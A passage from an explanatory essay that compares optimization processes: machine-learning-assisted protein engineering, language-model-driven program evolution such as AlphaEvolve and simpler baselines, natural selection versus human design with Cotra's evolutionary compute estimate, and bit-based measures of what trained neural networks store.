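| Model, stable training variants | 80 | up to 9.6% | up to 7.5 |
| Random sampling | 480 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Model, random training variants | 480 | 8.8% | 4.8 |
| Model, stable training variants | 480 | 15% to 92% | 5.5 to 8.2 |

In the preprint's main result, the best model found the top variant up to 77 times as often as the greedy walk, but it used 480 measurements to the walk's 80. With 80 measurements each, the ratio falls to 8, or 3 bits. Six greedy walks from unrelated starting points would also use 480 measurements, and at least one would find the top variant about 7% of the time. That is close to the 8.8% for the model with random training data, so most of the best model's advantage came from the stability predictions.

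The size of the advantage also depended on how strictly the predictions narrowed the training data. Drawing from the 3,200 variants with the best predicted stability gave 92%, compared with 15% for the top 1,600 and 30% for the top 32,000. An engineer working on a new protein would have to choose a cutoff without knowing which works best.

In *Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, Yang, Lal and colleagues (2025) simulated active learning on GB1 and on TrpB, part of an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. Each search measured 96 random variants and then four batches of 96 that a model chose. Active learning generally found better variants than the average greedy walk, but it again used about six times as many measurements as the walk. It also did better than random sampling. Describing the variants with numbers from a protein language model, which learns from the sequences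 of natural proteins, offered little benefit over listing their amino acids.

The definition of directed evolution also differs between simulations. In *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025), the basic method tests every single-mutation variant at each step and stops when none is better than the current sequence. This takes more measurements per step than fixing one position at a time, but it can return to a position after the others have changed.

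A broader comparison, *Evaluation of machine learning-assisted directed evolution across diverse combinatorial landscapes*, covers 16 landscapes and finds that models help most where directed evolution struggles. On the 12 landscapes where at least 1% of variants were active, the average results were less favorable to models than the GB1 figures suggest:

- A greedy walk measured 58 variants if three positions varied and 77 if four did. A model with random training data needed 192 measurements to do better.
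- Another blind method scanned each position, added up the effects of the mutations, and tested the 96 combinations with the highest totals. It measured at most 173 variants. The model needed 192 measurements to match the average fitness this method reached, and 480 to find the best variant about as often.

Choosing the training data with predictors that need no measurements of their own raised the model's average final fitness by 4% to 12% for most sample sizes. The advantage over the greedy walk was largest on landscapes with many local peaks, and it reached a factor of 3.5 on one version of TrpB.

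### Laboratory results

Yang and colleagues also tried their method in the laboratory, on a protein from a heat-loving microbe. They wanted it to catalyze a reaction unknown in nature and produce mainly one of two forms of the product. They varied five positions, which gives 3.2 million possible variants.

The search started with 216 random variants, followed by two batches of 90 that the model chose. The best variant raised the yield of the desired form from 12% to 93%. The 396 variants measured were about 0.01% of the possibilities.

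In the experiment, nearly a third of the first model-chosen batch beat the best of the 216 random variants. Another random variant would have had about a 1 in 217 chance of doing so. By this rough comparison, the model's proposals were about 70 times as likely as random ones to set a new record, an advantage of about 6 bits.

The advantage over directed evolution is harder to establish, because the study included no competing laboratory search. Yang and colleagues estimate that a greedy walk would have taken about five rounds, compared with three for their method, and acknowledge that they can't prove the walk would have failed. They deliberately chose a difficult case. In earlier tests, no single mutation at these positions improved the result much, and combining the most promising ones didn't work. The total of 396 leaves out those tests.

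Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve*, applied to three proteins in 2026, first uses protein language models or laboratory screens to find 15 to 20 mutations that help individually. Researchers then measure all 105 to 190 variants that combine two of these mutations. A neural network learns from these measurements how the mutations interact and predicts which combinations of up to seven will work best.

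| Protein | Variants measured | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| APEX, an enzyme | 100 to 200 | 256-fold over the natural version |
| dCasRx, an RNA-binding CRISPR protein | 100 to 200, after a scan of over 11,000 | 9.8-fold |
| An antibody | 100 to 200 | 2.7-fold in binding, 6.5-fold in expression |

A single mutation improved APEX 53-fold, and the rest of the combination improved it by a further factor of 4.8. The new version was also 4.8 times better than APEX2, which engineers had already optimized. For dCasRx, the initial scan accounts for over 98% of the measurements. The results show that a model can combine known mutations in a single round, but they don't include a comparison with blind mutation.

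*Rapid in silico directed evolution by a protein language model with EVOLVEpro* reports that combining a protein language model with active learning improved proteins by up to 100-fold in as few as four rounds. In *Enhanced Sequence-Activity Mapping and Evolution of Artificial Metalloenzymes by Active Learning*, Vornholt, Mutný and colleagues (2024) report about a tenfold increase in the share of tested variants that were hits. This hit rate is more useful than the size of the best improvement for comparing proposal methods. If hits are rare, a tenfold increase means that finding one takes about a tenth as many evaluations.

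### When blind mutation does as well

In *Advances in Machine Learning for Directed Evolution*, Wittmann (2026) is much less optimistic than in the preprint he led in 2020. He concludes that the best models for predicting fitness are consistently about as useful as linear regression. A linear model ranks variants by adding up the effects of their mutations, so it has no advantage over combining mutations that each help individually. When screening is cheap enough to find those mutations, he expects both approaches to yield similar proteins for the same screening budget, except on landscapes that a linear model describes poorly.

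Making the variants also costs money. Directed evolution can use random mutations, and two primers (short pieces of DNA that start the copying) are enough for a whole campaign. A model proposes specific variants, which a company usually has to synthesize. Fourteen long primers could supply at least seven site-saturation libraries, which together contain 133 variants. By Wittmann's calculation from May 2026 prices, the same money would buy only 11 genes of 500 DNA letters, or a pool of at most 100 shorter fragments.

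At those prices, the 180 genes that Yang and colleagues ordered would cost about as much as 230 primers. They still judged that their method took less time and screening than a greedy walk would have. They screened with gas chromatography, which is slow, and making fewer measurements can justify more expensive DNA.

Wittmann suggests using models to set the parameters of a random process instead of choosing individual variants. For example, a model could set the mix of DNA letters at each position so that a single synthesis produces a large library with many promising variants. The library would match the model's proposals less exactly but contain far more variants for the same money.

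Poor starting data can also remove the advantage. If only 1% of variants work, a random sample of 96 contains about one working variant on average, and none 38% of the time. The model then has almost no data for learning what makes a good variant better than a mediocre one. On landscapes with even fewer working variants, four rounds of active learning from random data did worse than one round of training on data a predictor had selected.

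*Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* describes a similar problem in later rounds, where testing only the variants with the highest predictions can produce a batch of near-duplicates that give the model little new information. FolDE starts its model with a protein language model's scores for how natural each sequence looks. In simulations on 20 proteins, it was 55% more likely than the best alternative to find a variant in the top 1%.

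### Language models as mutators

Random edits to a computer program usually break it, so blind mutation works even less well on code than on proteins. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, have a language model write the variants instead. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's loop:

1. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs.
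2. The system draws earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt. The language model responds with a modified program.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new program.
4. The highest-ranking correct programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

To keep the programs varied, the system may divide them into separate populations or save the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. After AlphaEvolve's release, other groups built similar open-source systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025).

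Protein studies usually change how variants are proposed and keep selection, while studies of program search with language models more often keep the model and remove selection. If the results hardly change without selection, the model's proposals account for most of the success.

### Removing selection from program search

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared ShinkaEvolve with two simpler methods. Independent sampling gives a language model the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran successfully, asks for another batch, and repeats this for a few rounds. Neither method uses scores to decide which programs the model sees.

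Each method had $20 per problem for nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. ShinkaEvolve went through 500 to 800 generations for that money. Independent sampling matched or beat it on four problems and sequential sampling on six. Results for five of the problems show how mixed the comparison was:

| Problem | Better is | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
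| Packing circles in a square | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Sequential sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, tied on two and did worse on three. Repeated selection by score therefore gave no clear advantage at this budget, but ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so the result doesn't establish that sequential sampling is better. Sequential and independent sampling took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they could test many programs at once.

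The pattern was similar on ten difficult optimization tasks involving scheduling and planning, where each method generated 50 programs. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks. Choosing the best of 50 programs supplies at most 5.6 bits of information, so nearly everything else must have come from the language model.

In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, in only two, while sequential sampling did so in six. Access to earlier programs therefore seems to help on some tasks, even when those programs aren't selected by score.

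Larger budgets may also change the results. On the sphere problem, AlphaEvolve reached 593, far above all three methods in the table. Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge. They still expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets, and cite a later study in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs for hundreds of dollars per experiment.

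*CodeEvolve* (2025) offers contrary evidence. It compares a full evolutionary system with a simpler one and with repeated prompting, using a 30-billion-parameter language model. On a 32-circle packing problem, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26 circles, the simpler system needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one.

These results don't necessarily conflict. CodeEvolve's repeated prompting never showed the model any new programs, whereas Gideoni and colleagues' sequential sampling did. CodeEvolve also used a different language model, and a weaker model may need more help from selection. Running both sets of methods with several language models would test this.

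### Knowledge in the prompt and the problem

The information a language model receives before the search can matter more than the search method. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the circle problem with expert hints in the prompt, and it found the best known result every time. Without the hints, it did so in one run out of three.

Reformulating the problem had an even larger effect. For the uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods had all lowered the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions. ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large.

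A system can also gather knowledge during the search. DeepEvolve has a language model look up and summarize research before it changes a program. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) tests the system with and without this step. On a molecule-prediction task, DeepEvolve raised the score from 0.791 to 0.797 without research and to 0.815 with it.

CVEvolve also lets the model inspect data, write its own tests and revise its ideas before completing a round. On one image-analysis task, *CVEvolve* (2026) reports an error of 0.12 on new data, compared with 0.23 for OpenEvolve after 500 iterations. A CVEvolve round can involve far more work than an OpenEvolve iteration, so running equal numbers of each would not make the comparison fair.

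Language models also do some work that other methods could do equally well. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) took single programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their adjustable numbers, using Bayesian optimization, which also uses a statistical model to choose trials. The tuned programs often matched or beat the best program from the full run. The useful structural changes had come early, and much of the later work was adjusting numbers.

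### Counting the cost of the proposals

Machine-learning-assisted directed evolution assumes that a prediction takes far fewer resources than a laboratory measurement. *Bayesian optimization with evolutionary and structure-based regularization for directed protein evolution* calls this assumption almost always valid. It can easily fail for programs, because running a large language model may take far more computation than testing the code it writes.

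Suppose that evaluating a candidate takes e operations, generating a proposal takes g, and training the model took T, which we divide among the M proposals it will ever make. Blind mutations take almost no computation to generate. If successes are rare, the model saves computation only if its proposals are more likely to succeed than blind ones by a factor greater than

1 + (g + T/M) / e.

For example, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations, at 6 operations per parameter per token. If the model processes 10,000 tokens for each proposal, at 2 operations per parameter per token, generating one takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations. The table gives the factor the model must exceed under three ways of counting the training operations. The second divides them among 3 billion proposals, and the third counts them all toward one search with 600 proposals.

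| Operations per evaluation | Training not counted | Training shared | One search pays for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ (about a second on one processor core) | 20,000 | 40,000 | 100 billion |
| 10¹⁴ (about three hours on the same core) | 3 | 5 | 10 million |
| 10¹⁶ (about twelve days on the same core) | 1.02 | 1.04 | 100,000 |

A 70-fold advantage, like the one over random variants in Yang and colleagues' first batch, would justify using the model in the lower two rows if many searches used the same trained model. The same advantage would be far too small in the first row, where blind mutation could test 20,000 programs with the computation that one model proposal takes. Language models may have a much larger advantage on code, since so few random edits produce a program that runs, but none of the program studies above measured it against blind mutation.

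Counting the full training cost against one search makes sense only for a model trained for that search. Dividing the cost across all uses is more reasonable for a general-purpose model, but each search's share then depends on a guess about future use. The $20 budgets don't require this guess because they use market prices, which come to 2.5 to 4 cents per ShinkaEvolve generation. Those prices include whatever share of the training cost the provider chooses to recover.

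None of these figures include human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring to guide it toward valid solutions. That work doesn't affect the ranking of two methods that use the same finished setup, but it matters when comparing the whole process with a mathematician working on the problem directly.

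## Compare natural selection with human design

People also design machines and programs directly, without waiting for a useful mutation. Yudkowsky has argued since 2007 that this makes human design faster than natural selection by many powers of ten. The argument is strong for machines with many interdependent parts, but comparisons of finished products such as wings and airliners are much less one-sided.

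### How slowly a better gene spreads

*Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an essay Yudkowsky published in 2007, starts with a mutation whose carriers have 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. In a population of N, the mutation takes about

2 ln(N) / s

generations to spread to everyone. The formula follows from the ratio of carriers to non-carriers. This ratio grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, and it has to rise from about 1/N to about N, a factor of N². With a 3% advantage and a population of 100,000, that takes 768 generations.

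Chance eliminates most useful mutations long before that. A new mutation with a small advantage s has only about a 2s chance of spreading, or 6% in this example. In a population of a million, with Yudkowsky's figure of one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, a particular mutation occurs about once in 100 generations. On average, it takes about 1,700 generations for a copy that will spread to appear, and about 900 more for it to spread through the population. For humans, that is roughly 65,000 years.

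These formulas give generations, though, and not years. Bacteria that divide every 20 minutes get through 768 generations in 11 days.

Natural selection also requires extra deaths. According to a review essay in Inference, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane pointed out that a new gene can replace an old one only if carriers of the old one die or fail to reproduce more often than carriers of the new one. In the simplest model, these extra deaths add up to about N ln N in a population of N, regardless of the size of the new gene's advantage, because a gene with a smaller advantage causes fewer deaths per generation but takes more generations to spread. For a population of 100,000, one replacement takes about 1.15 million deaths. Replacing many genes can take fewer deaths than the sum of these figures, because one death can remove several inferior genes at once.

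Yudkowsky tried to extend this reasoning in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, which argued that the useful part of the human genome must fit into 25 megabytes. His simulation didn't reproduce the result, and he advised readers not to cite it. The formulas for the spread of a single gene don't depend on this calculation.

Evolution is slowest when genes depend on one another. Independent improvements can spread at the same time, as in Wilf and Ewens's model, but a gene B that helps only in the presence of gene A is unlikely to spread until A is common. Suppose B gives a 5% advantage to organisms that have A, and only 1% of them do. B's average advantage is then 0.05%, and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. Yudkowsky (2013) uses this in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* to explain why human brains look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains. Selection for intelligence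 may have been intense, but a few hundred thousand generations are enough for only a limited number of changes that build on one another.

### What a designer does instead

The 2007 essay points out that a programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. They can make a part that is useless until another part exists, change several parts together, and trace a failed test to the component that caused it. Natural selection can do none of these, since each change has to increase fitness when it appears, or at least do little harm.

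Programmers also copy one another's work. A better snake venom does nothing for lions or foxes, because they can't inherit snake genes. (Bacteria are a partial exception, since they can pick up genes from other species.)

Yudkowsky's favorite example is the wheel. In 2007 he knew of only three freely rotating wheels in nature, including the bacterial flagellum (a spinning tail) and ATP synthase (an enzyme that supplies cells with usable energy). Wheels work very well in ATP synthase, so he attributes their rarity to the lack of useful intermediate forms, because half a wheel and axle doesn't help an animal. Wheels may also be rare partly because they are of little use on rough ground.

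Yudkowsky (2013) concludes from such cases that any given advance should be easier for engineers than for selection, and that evolved products remain ahead in some areas only because selection had a head start of billions of years. This is hard to test because the head start could explain any failure by engineers, including their inability so far to build a self-replicating machine the size of a butterfly, which he concedes.

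The argument also relies on careful formulas for natural selection but only an anecdote for human design. Nobody has measured the programmer's afternoon in the same units as the 768 generations. The argument is most convincing where people can predict what a change will do. Protein engineers often can't, so many of them still rely on random mutation.

### Wings, airliners and other products

Another approach is to compare what the two processes have made. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, briefly compared several human technologies with their natural counterparts. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reports that the human versions tended to be 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost and 10 to 1,000 times worse in energy consumption.

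Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. She compared running a brain to a product's energy consumption, and a brain's development from birth to adulthood to the product's manufacture. This is one reason she assumed that an AI might need about ten times as much computation to run as a brain does, but about 1,000 times as much to train as a brain performs while growing up. She calls the second factor somewhat arbitrary. Christiano's ranges are wide and come from a brief investigation. A gap measured in one year may also be quite different a few decades later.

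"Evolution mostly won" on the energy efficiency of flight, according to the post *flights of wonder*. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, scores each flyer by its mass times the distance it travels, divided by the energy it uses. The best animal was the albatross, with 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-meters per joule, and the best machine was the Boeing 747-400, with 0.39 to 0.83. The albatross was therefore roughly two to eight times as efficient.

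Some animals do worse than some machines. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* gives the monarch 0.065 to 0.36 on the same scale, below the 747, though it describes the figures as very rough.

Comparing distance per joule without multiplying by mass reverses that result. A monarch flies 100 to 600 meters on a joule, whereas a fully loaded 747, at about 400 metric tons, moves one or two thousandths of a millimeter. A flyer scores well on this measure mostly by being small. Multiplying by mass corrects for size but counts the flyer's own body as cargo, while an airline cares about passengers and freight. A 747 also uses more energy because it flies about ten times as fast as an albatross.

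Wind complicates the comparison further. Albatrosses and monarchs get much of their energy from moving air, which doesn't count as energy used. Human-built gliders also use moving air and can stay up for hours without fuel.

A fair measure would be one that both processes were under pressure to improve. The albatross was selected for its number of descendants and the 747 was designed for something closer to an airline's profit, so no single number is fair to both. Energy per kilogram carried is still a reasonable choice for comparing how close each comes to the physical limits of flight. If manufacture counts as well, the butterfly has an enormous advantage, because it grows from an egg on a diet of leaves.

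These scores don't measure how fast the search was. Birds have been flying for about 150 million years, while powered airplanes had existed for 86 years when the 747-400 entered service in 1989. The albatross's better score is compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that design is much faster than evolution. But it counts against a stronger claim that people sometimes draw from his argument, that designed products are already better.

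### The operations performed by evolving brains

Cotra also put a price on evolution's search as a whole. Her estimate covers the operations performed by all nervous systems from the first animals with neurons to modern humans:

1. Nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
2. About 10²¹ nematodes (small worms) are alive at any time, and each performs perhaps 10,000 operations per second. Together they perform 10²⁵.
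3. Multiplying the two gives 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra uses nematodes to represent all other animals. She estimates that all humans alive in 2020 together performed about 7 × 10²⁴ operations per second, nearly as many as the nematodes, but large populations of animals with large brains are recent. She therefore assumes that the average ancestor performed about as many operations per second as a nematode.

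The estimate of 10⁴¹ operations is the computation needed to run all the evaluations, and the number of evaluations is far smaller. If the average life lasted 12 days, that computation would cover about 10³¹ lives, at 10¹⁰ operations each.

One doubtful step is the choice of population. The 10²¹ nematodes belong to a whole phylum with a great many species, while the human line passed through one breeding population at a time. Trials in other species affected our ancestors only through their environment. Counting every lineage makes sense when estimating how much search it took for intelligence to evolve somewhere on Earth, but it greatly overstates the search within the human line.

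Another objection is that the estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment, without which a nervous system can't evolve. Sempere (2022) makes this argument in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects this and other criticisms, including estimates by Ege Erdil and the blogger meanderingmoose. It adds two new estimates, which convert energy into operations at the efficiency of a human body or brain.

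| What the estimate counts | Operations |
|---|---|
| Energy, at the efficiency of a human body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Energy, at the efficiency of a human brain | 6 × 10⁴⁰ |
| Nervous systems (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |
| Energy, at the theoretical limit of efficiency (Erdil) | 10⁴⁵ |
| Simulation of the Earth's molecules (meanderingmoose) | 10⁶⁰ |

The three lowest figures are close together, but that is weak support for any of them. Ahuja and Schmidt say the energy estimates start from the sunlight that reaches Earth. At a brain's efficiency, all the sunlight that reached Earth in the past 10¹⁶ seconds would power about 10⁴⁷ operations, so the lower figures must be based on only a tiny share of that sunlight.

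The highest figure is an estimate of the computation evolution actually performed. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that this may not be the amount people would need to repeat the process on a computer. They would have to simulate every molecule only if every molecule mattered, and a much cruder simulation might be enough.

### How the estimate has held up

Cotra used 10⁴¹ as something close to an upper limit and gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast. She estimated about a 10% chance that training transformative AI with 2020 methods would take even more computation. She argued that ecology sets the size of natural populations, so nothing keeps them small enough to save computation, and that luck often decides which animals survive. An engineer could use smaller populations and tests that are less affected by luck.

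Her best evidence came from machine learning. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ operations to train. By the estimate above, early animals together performed that many in a hundredth of a second. If gradient descent were no more efficient than selection, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first animals with neurons, which were probably similar to tiny jellyfish.

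Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight of the evolutionary estimate to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, and that Yudkowsky would discard Cotra's whole framework. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves thought by 2023 that Cotra's report had become less informative, since forecasters could extrapolate from the progress of actual systems.

Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls the wider report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s and credits it with predicting the AI boom. That success came from the report's emphasis on scaling up neural networks, and it is little evidence for or against the 10⁴¹ figure. No training run has come close to that figure, so nobody has tested it directly.

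### Only successful planets have observers

Even a perfect count of evolution's operations on Earth could greatly understate how hard intelligence is to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom analyzed this problem in 2012. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, the people on that planet will still find that it evolved there. We therefore can't judge from the existence of intelligence on Earth alone whether it was likely to evolve.

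The timing of evolution's successes can mislead in the same way. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this with lockpickers. Suppose lock A takes from 0 to 200 hours to open, with all times equally likely, and lock B takes from 0 to 20 hours. Each lockpicker has two hours to open both. Only about one in 2,000 succeeds, and those who do spend an average of 40 minutes on each lock. Someone who met only the successful lockpickers would conclude that the locks were equally hard, although A takes ten times as long as B on average.

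If the evolution of intelligence included several hard steps, each usually taking longer than a planet stays habitable, we should expect them to be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. The origin of life and the appearance of multicellular organisms fit this pattern. The few million years from *Australopithecus* to modern humans are too short to plausibly contain a hard step, and the 50 million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans probably are too. The observation selection effect may therefore hide great difficulty early in the history of life, but probably not in its most recent part.

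How far to raise the estimate is disputed, partly because philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Ahuja and Schmidt cite Erdil's correction of up to a factor of a million, which would raise the estimate from 10⁴¹ to as much as 10⁴⁷.

Yudkowsky replies that a hard step for selection need not be hard for an engineer. People make wheels easily, and they have had no special trouble building complex things out of complex parts, though evolution took billions of years to do so. But the origin of self-replication is plausibly a hard step too, and engineers have not yet managed it. Because of the selection effect, evolution's success at a problem is a poor guarantee that the problem is tractable, but the effect can't be used to estimate how hard the problem is for a designer.

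### What to charge to the designer

Some programmers think Yudkowsky has the ranking backwards. Willison (2007) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the operating system Linux, warning against believing that anyone can design something better than the results of "ruthless massively parallel trial-and-error with a feedback cycle". A reader commenting on Econlib's *Hayekian Linux* (2007) largely agreed but saw room for a designer as well. The reader argued that breeders developed the Honeycrisp apple far faster than undirected effort would have, and that the people who send in feedback on Linux are intelligent too.

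Parallel trials help most with finding improvements. They don't shorten a chain of changes that depend on one another, and a larger population takes slightly longer to adopt each change. Increasing the population from 100,000 to 500,000 produces five times as many mutations per generation, but a gene with a 3% advantage then takes 875 generations to spread instead of 768. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay made a narrower point that this objection doesn't refute: trial and error can still be the best method when trials take few resources, or when nobody understands the problem well enough to reason about it.

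A deeper reply is that human design is itself cumulative trial and error. Quintin Pope points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that in most species, what an animal learns dies with it. Through culture, humans pass on part of what they learn, so each generation starts with the results of earlier trials. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* makes a similar point about Einstein, whose insights depended on earlier discoveries and on his being born at the right time. The programmer's afternoon of work likewise relies on programming languages, processors and mathematics that other people developed over centuries.

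By Cotra's figures, human design has used far less computation than evolution, even if all human thought is counted as design. She estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. About 10¹¹ people have ever lived, so all human thought comes to roughly 10³⁵ operations, a millionth of her estimate for evolution. That total includes every failed invention and a great deal of thinking unrelated to design.

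If we count the selection that produced the brain as part of the designer's search, the total includes evolution's 10⁴¹ operations, and design can never take less search than evolution. *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky, attributes the speed of human designers to the millions of years of selection that shaped them. Whether to count those years depends on the purpose of the comparison, as it does with the compute used to train a language model that proposes mutations. They count when measuring how much search led to the first transistor, but they don't matter to someone deciding whether to design or breed the next one, because the brain already exists.

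The comparison can also wrongly suggest that evolution has a goal. Yudkowsky's essays contain both a rejection of this idea and language that implies it. *An Alien God* says that there is only cause and effect, with a separate evolution in every breeding population. *Thou Art Godshatter* repeats that foxes and rabbits evolve against each other, but describes selection within a species as "purely obsessed with inclusive genetic fitness", a measure of how many copies of its genes an organism passes on.

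That phrase correctly names what selection favors, but it is literally wrong because selection has no aims. Intelligence spreads only where it increases the number of descendants, and for nearly all of Cotra's nematodes it apparently didn't. Her 10⁴¹ operations are therefore the computation used to evolve everything in animals with nervous systems, from venom to wings, not the amount needed to search for intelligence. A breeder who rewarded intelligence in every generation might need far fewer operations.

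## Measure how much optimization a trained network has received

Counting operations, as Cotra does for evolution, measures how much computation a search used but not how much optimization ended up in the result. For neural networks, researchers have used bits to measure four things: how much data the weights can store, how far training compresses the data, how rare the trained network is among random ones, and how much feedback training supplied. These measurements can differ by factors of thousands, so a figure in bits is hard to interpret without knowing which of the four it refers to.

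### What the weights can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random text, which has no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. After training, they calculated how many bits were needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. The reduction from the original number of bits is the amount the model memorized.

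The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger ones, the amount they memorized leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits held no data. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the text. The models had at most about 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to models with billions is an extrapolation.

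Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information language models store. They invented biographies that gave each person's date and place of birth, university, field of study and employer, about 48 bits per person excluding the name. A model trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and one trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce storage, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training data, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored only a twentieth as much about those facts as they did without the useless text.

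*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 paper, summarizes the earlier estimates as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 to 0.83 for small Transformers that had to memorize random labels, so the figure depends on the data and the training as well as the network.

Capacity is also a poor measure of what training has achieved. The models trained on random text had stored as much as they could, but had learned nothing that would help them predict another sequence.

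### How far training compresses the data

Another approach measures how much a network's predictions shorten the data as it learns. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same images, the same untrained network and the same training procedure, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first label in a code based on the network's predictions, in which likely labels take fewer bits. Both then train on that label, which gives them identical networks again, and go on to the next. This is called prequential coding, and the total length of the message is

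L = −Σ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives the correct label yᵢ for image xᵢ after training on the earlier examples. The sender never has to transmit the weights, because the receiver rebuilds them.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compressed the MNIST digit labels to 4,100 bits this way, about 2% of their original length. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 80,000 parameters could store 288,000 bits, more than the uncompressed labels contain.

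The message also includes the bits needed to encode labels that even the final network predicts badly. To estimate what the network itself learned, researchers subtract the length of the same data coded with the final network. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area between the loss curve for a single pass through the data and the curve's final level. Suppose a language model's loss falls in a straight line from 11 to 3 bits per token over the first billion tokens and then stays at 3. The area is 4 gigabits, and training on another trillion tokens at the same loss adds nothing to it.

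*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses this estimate because it needs only the loss curve of an existing run, but warns that it isn't rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that a related quantity, prequential regret, is an upper bound on a description length for the trained parameters. The bound can be loose. For example, an optimizer that needs twice as many tokens for the same descent in loss gets an area of 8 gigabits instead of 4, even if it ends with the same network. Using the area to measure "optimization received" would therefore give the slower optimizer more credit.

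### How rare the network is

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate how likely random weights are to produce a network that behaves like the trained one. Their method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. Repeating this in many directions gives an estimate of the size of the region in which networks behave almost identically, weighted by the distribution that supplies the starting weights for training.

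For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, the estimated chance is one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 1.2 gigabits, or 39 bits per parameter. A parameter usually takes up 16 or 32 bits of memory, so the 39 bits can't be an amount of stored data.

The figure is probably too high. The region extends much farther in some directions than in others, and random directions mostly miss the long ones, which makes the region look too small. Sampling the flatter directions more often considerably increased the region's estimated size, but nobody knows how close that estimate is to the true size. The figure also depends on how similar the predictions have to be. Allowing ten times as much difference lowers the figure by about 1.7 bits per parameter.

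Rarity resembles outcome bits but is based on a much smaller set of networks. Outcome bits would count every network that performs at least as well as the trained one, while this method counts only networks close to the trained one that make nearly the same predictions.

A rarer network isn't necessarily better. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier to do well on its training images and badly on a separate set. It was rarer than a normally trained classifier but generalized worse.

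### How much feedback training supplied

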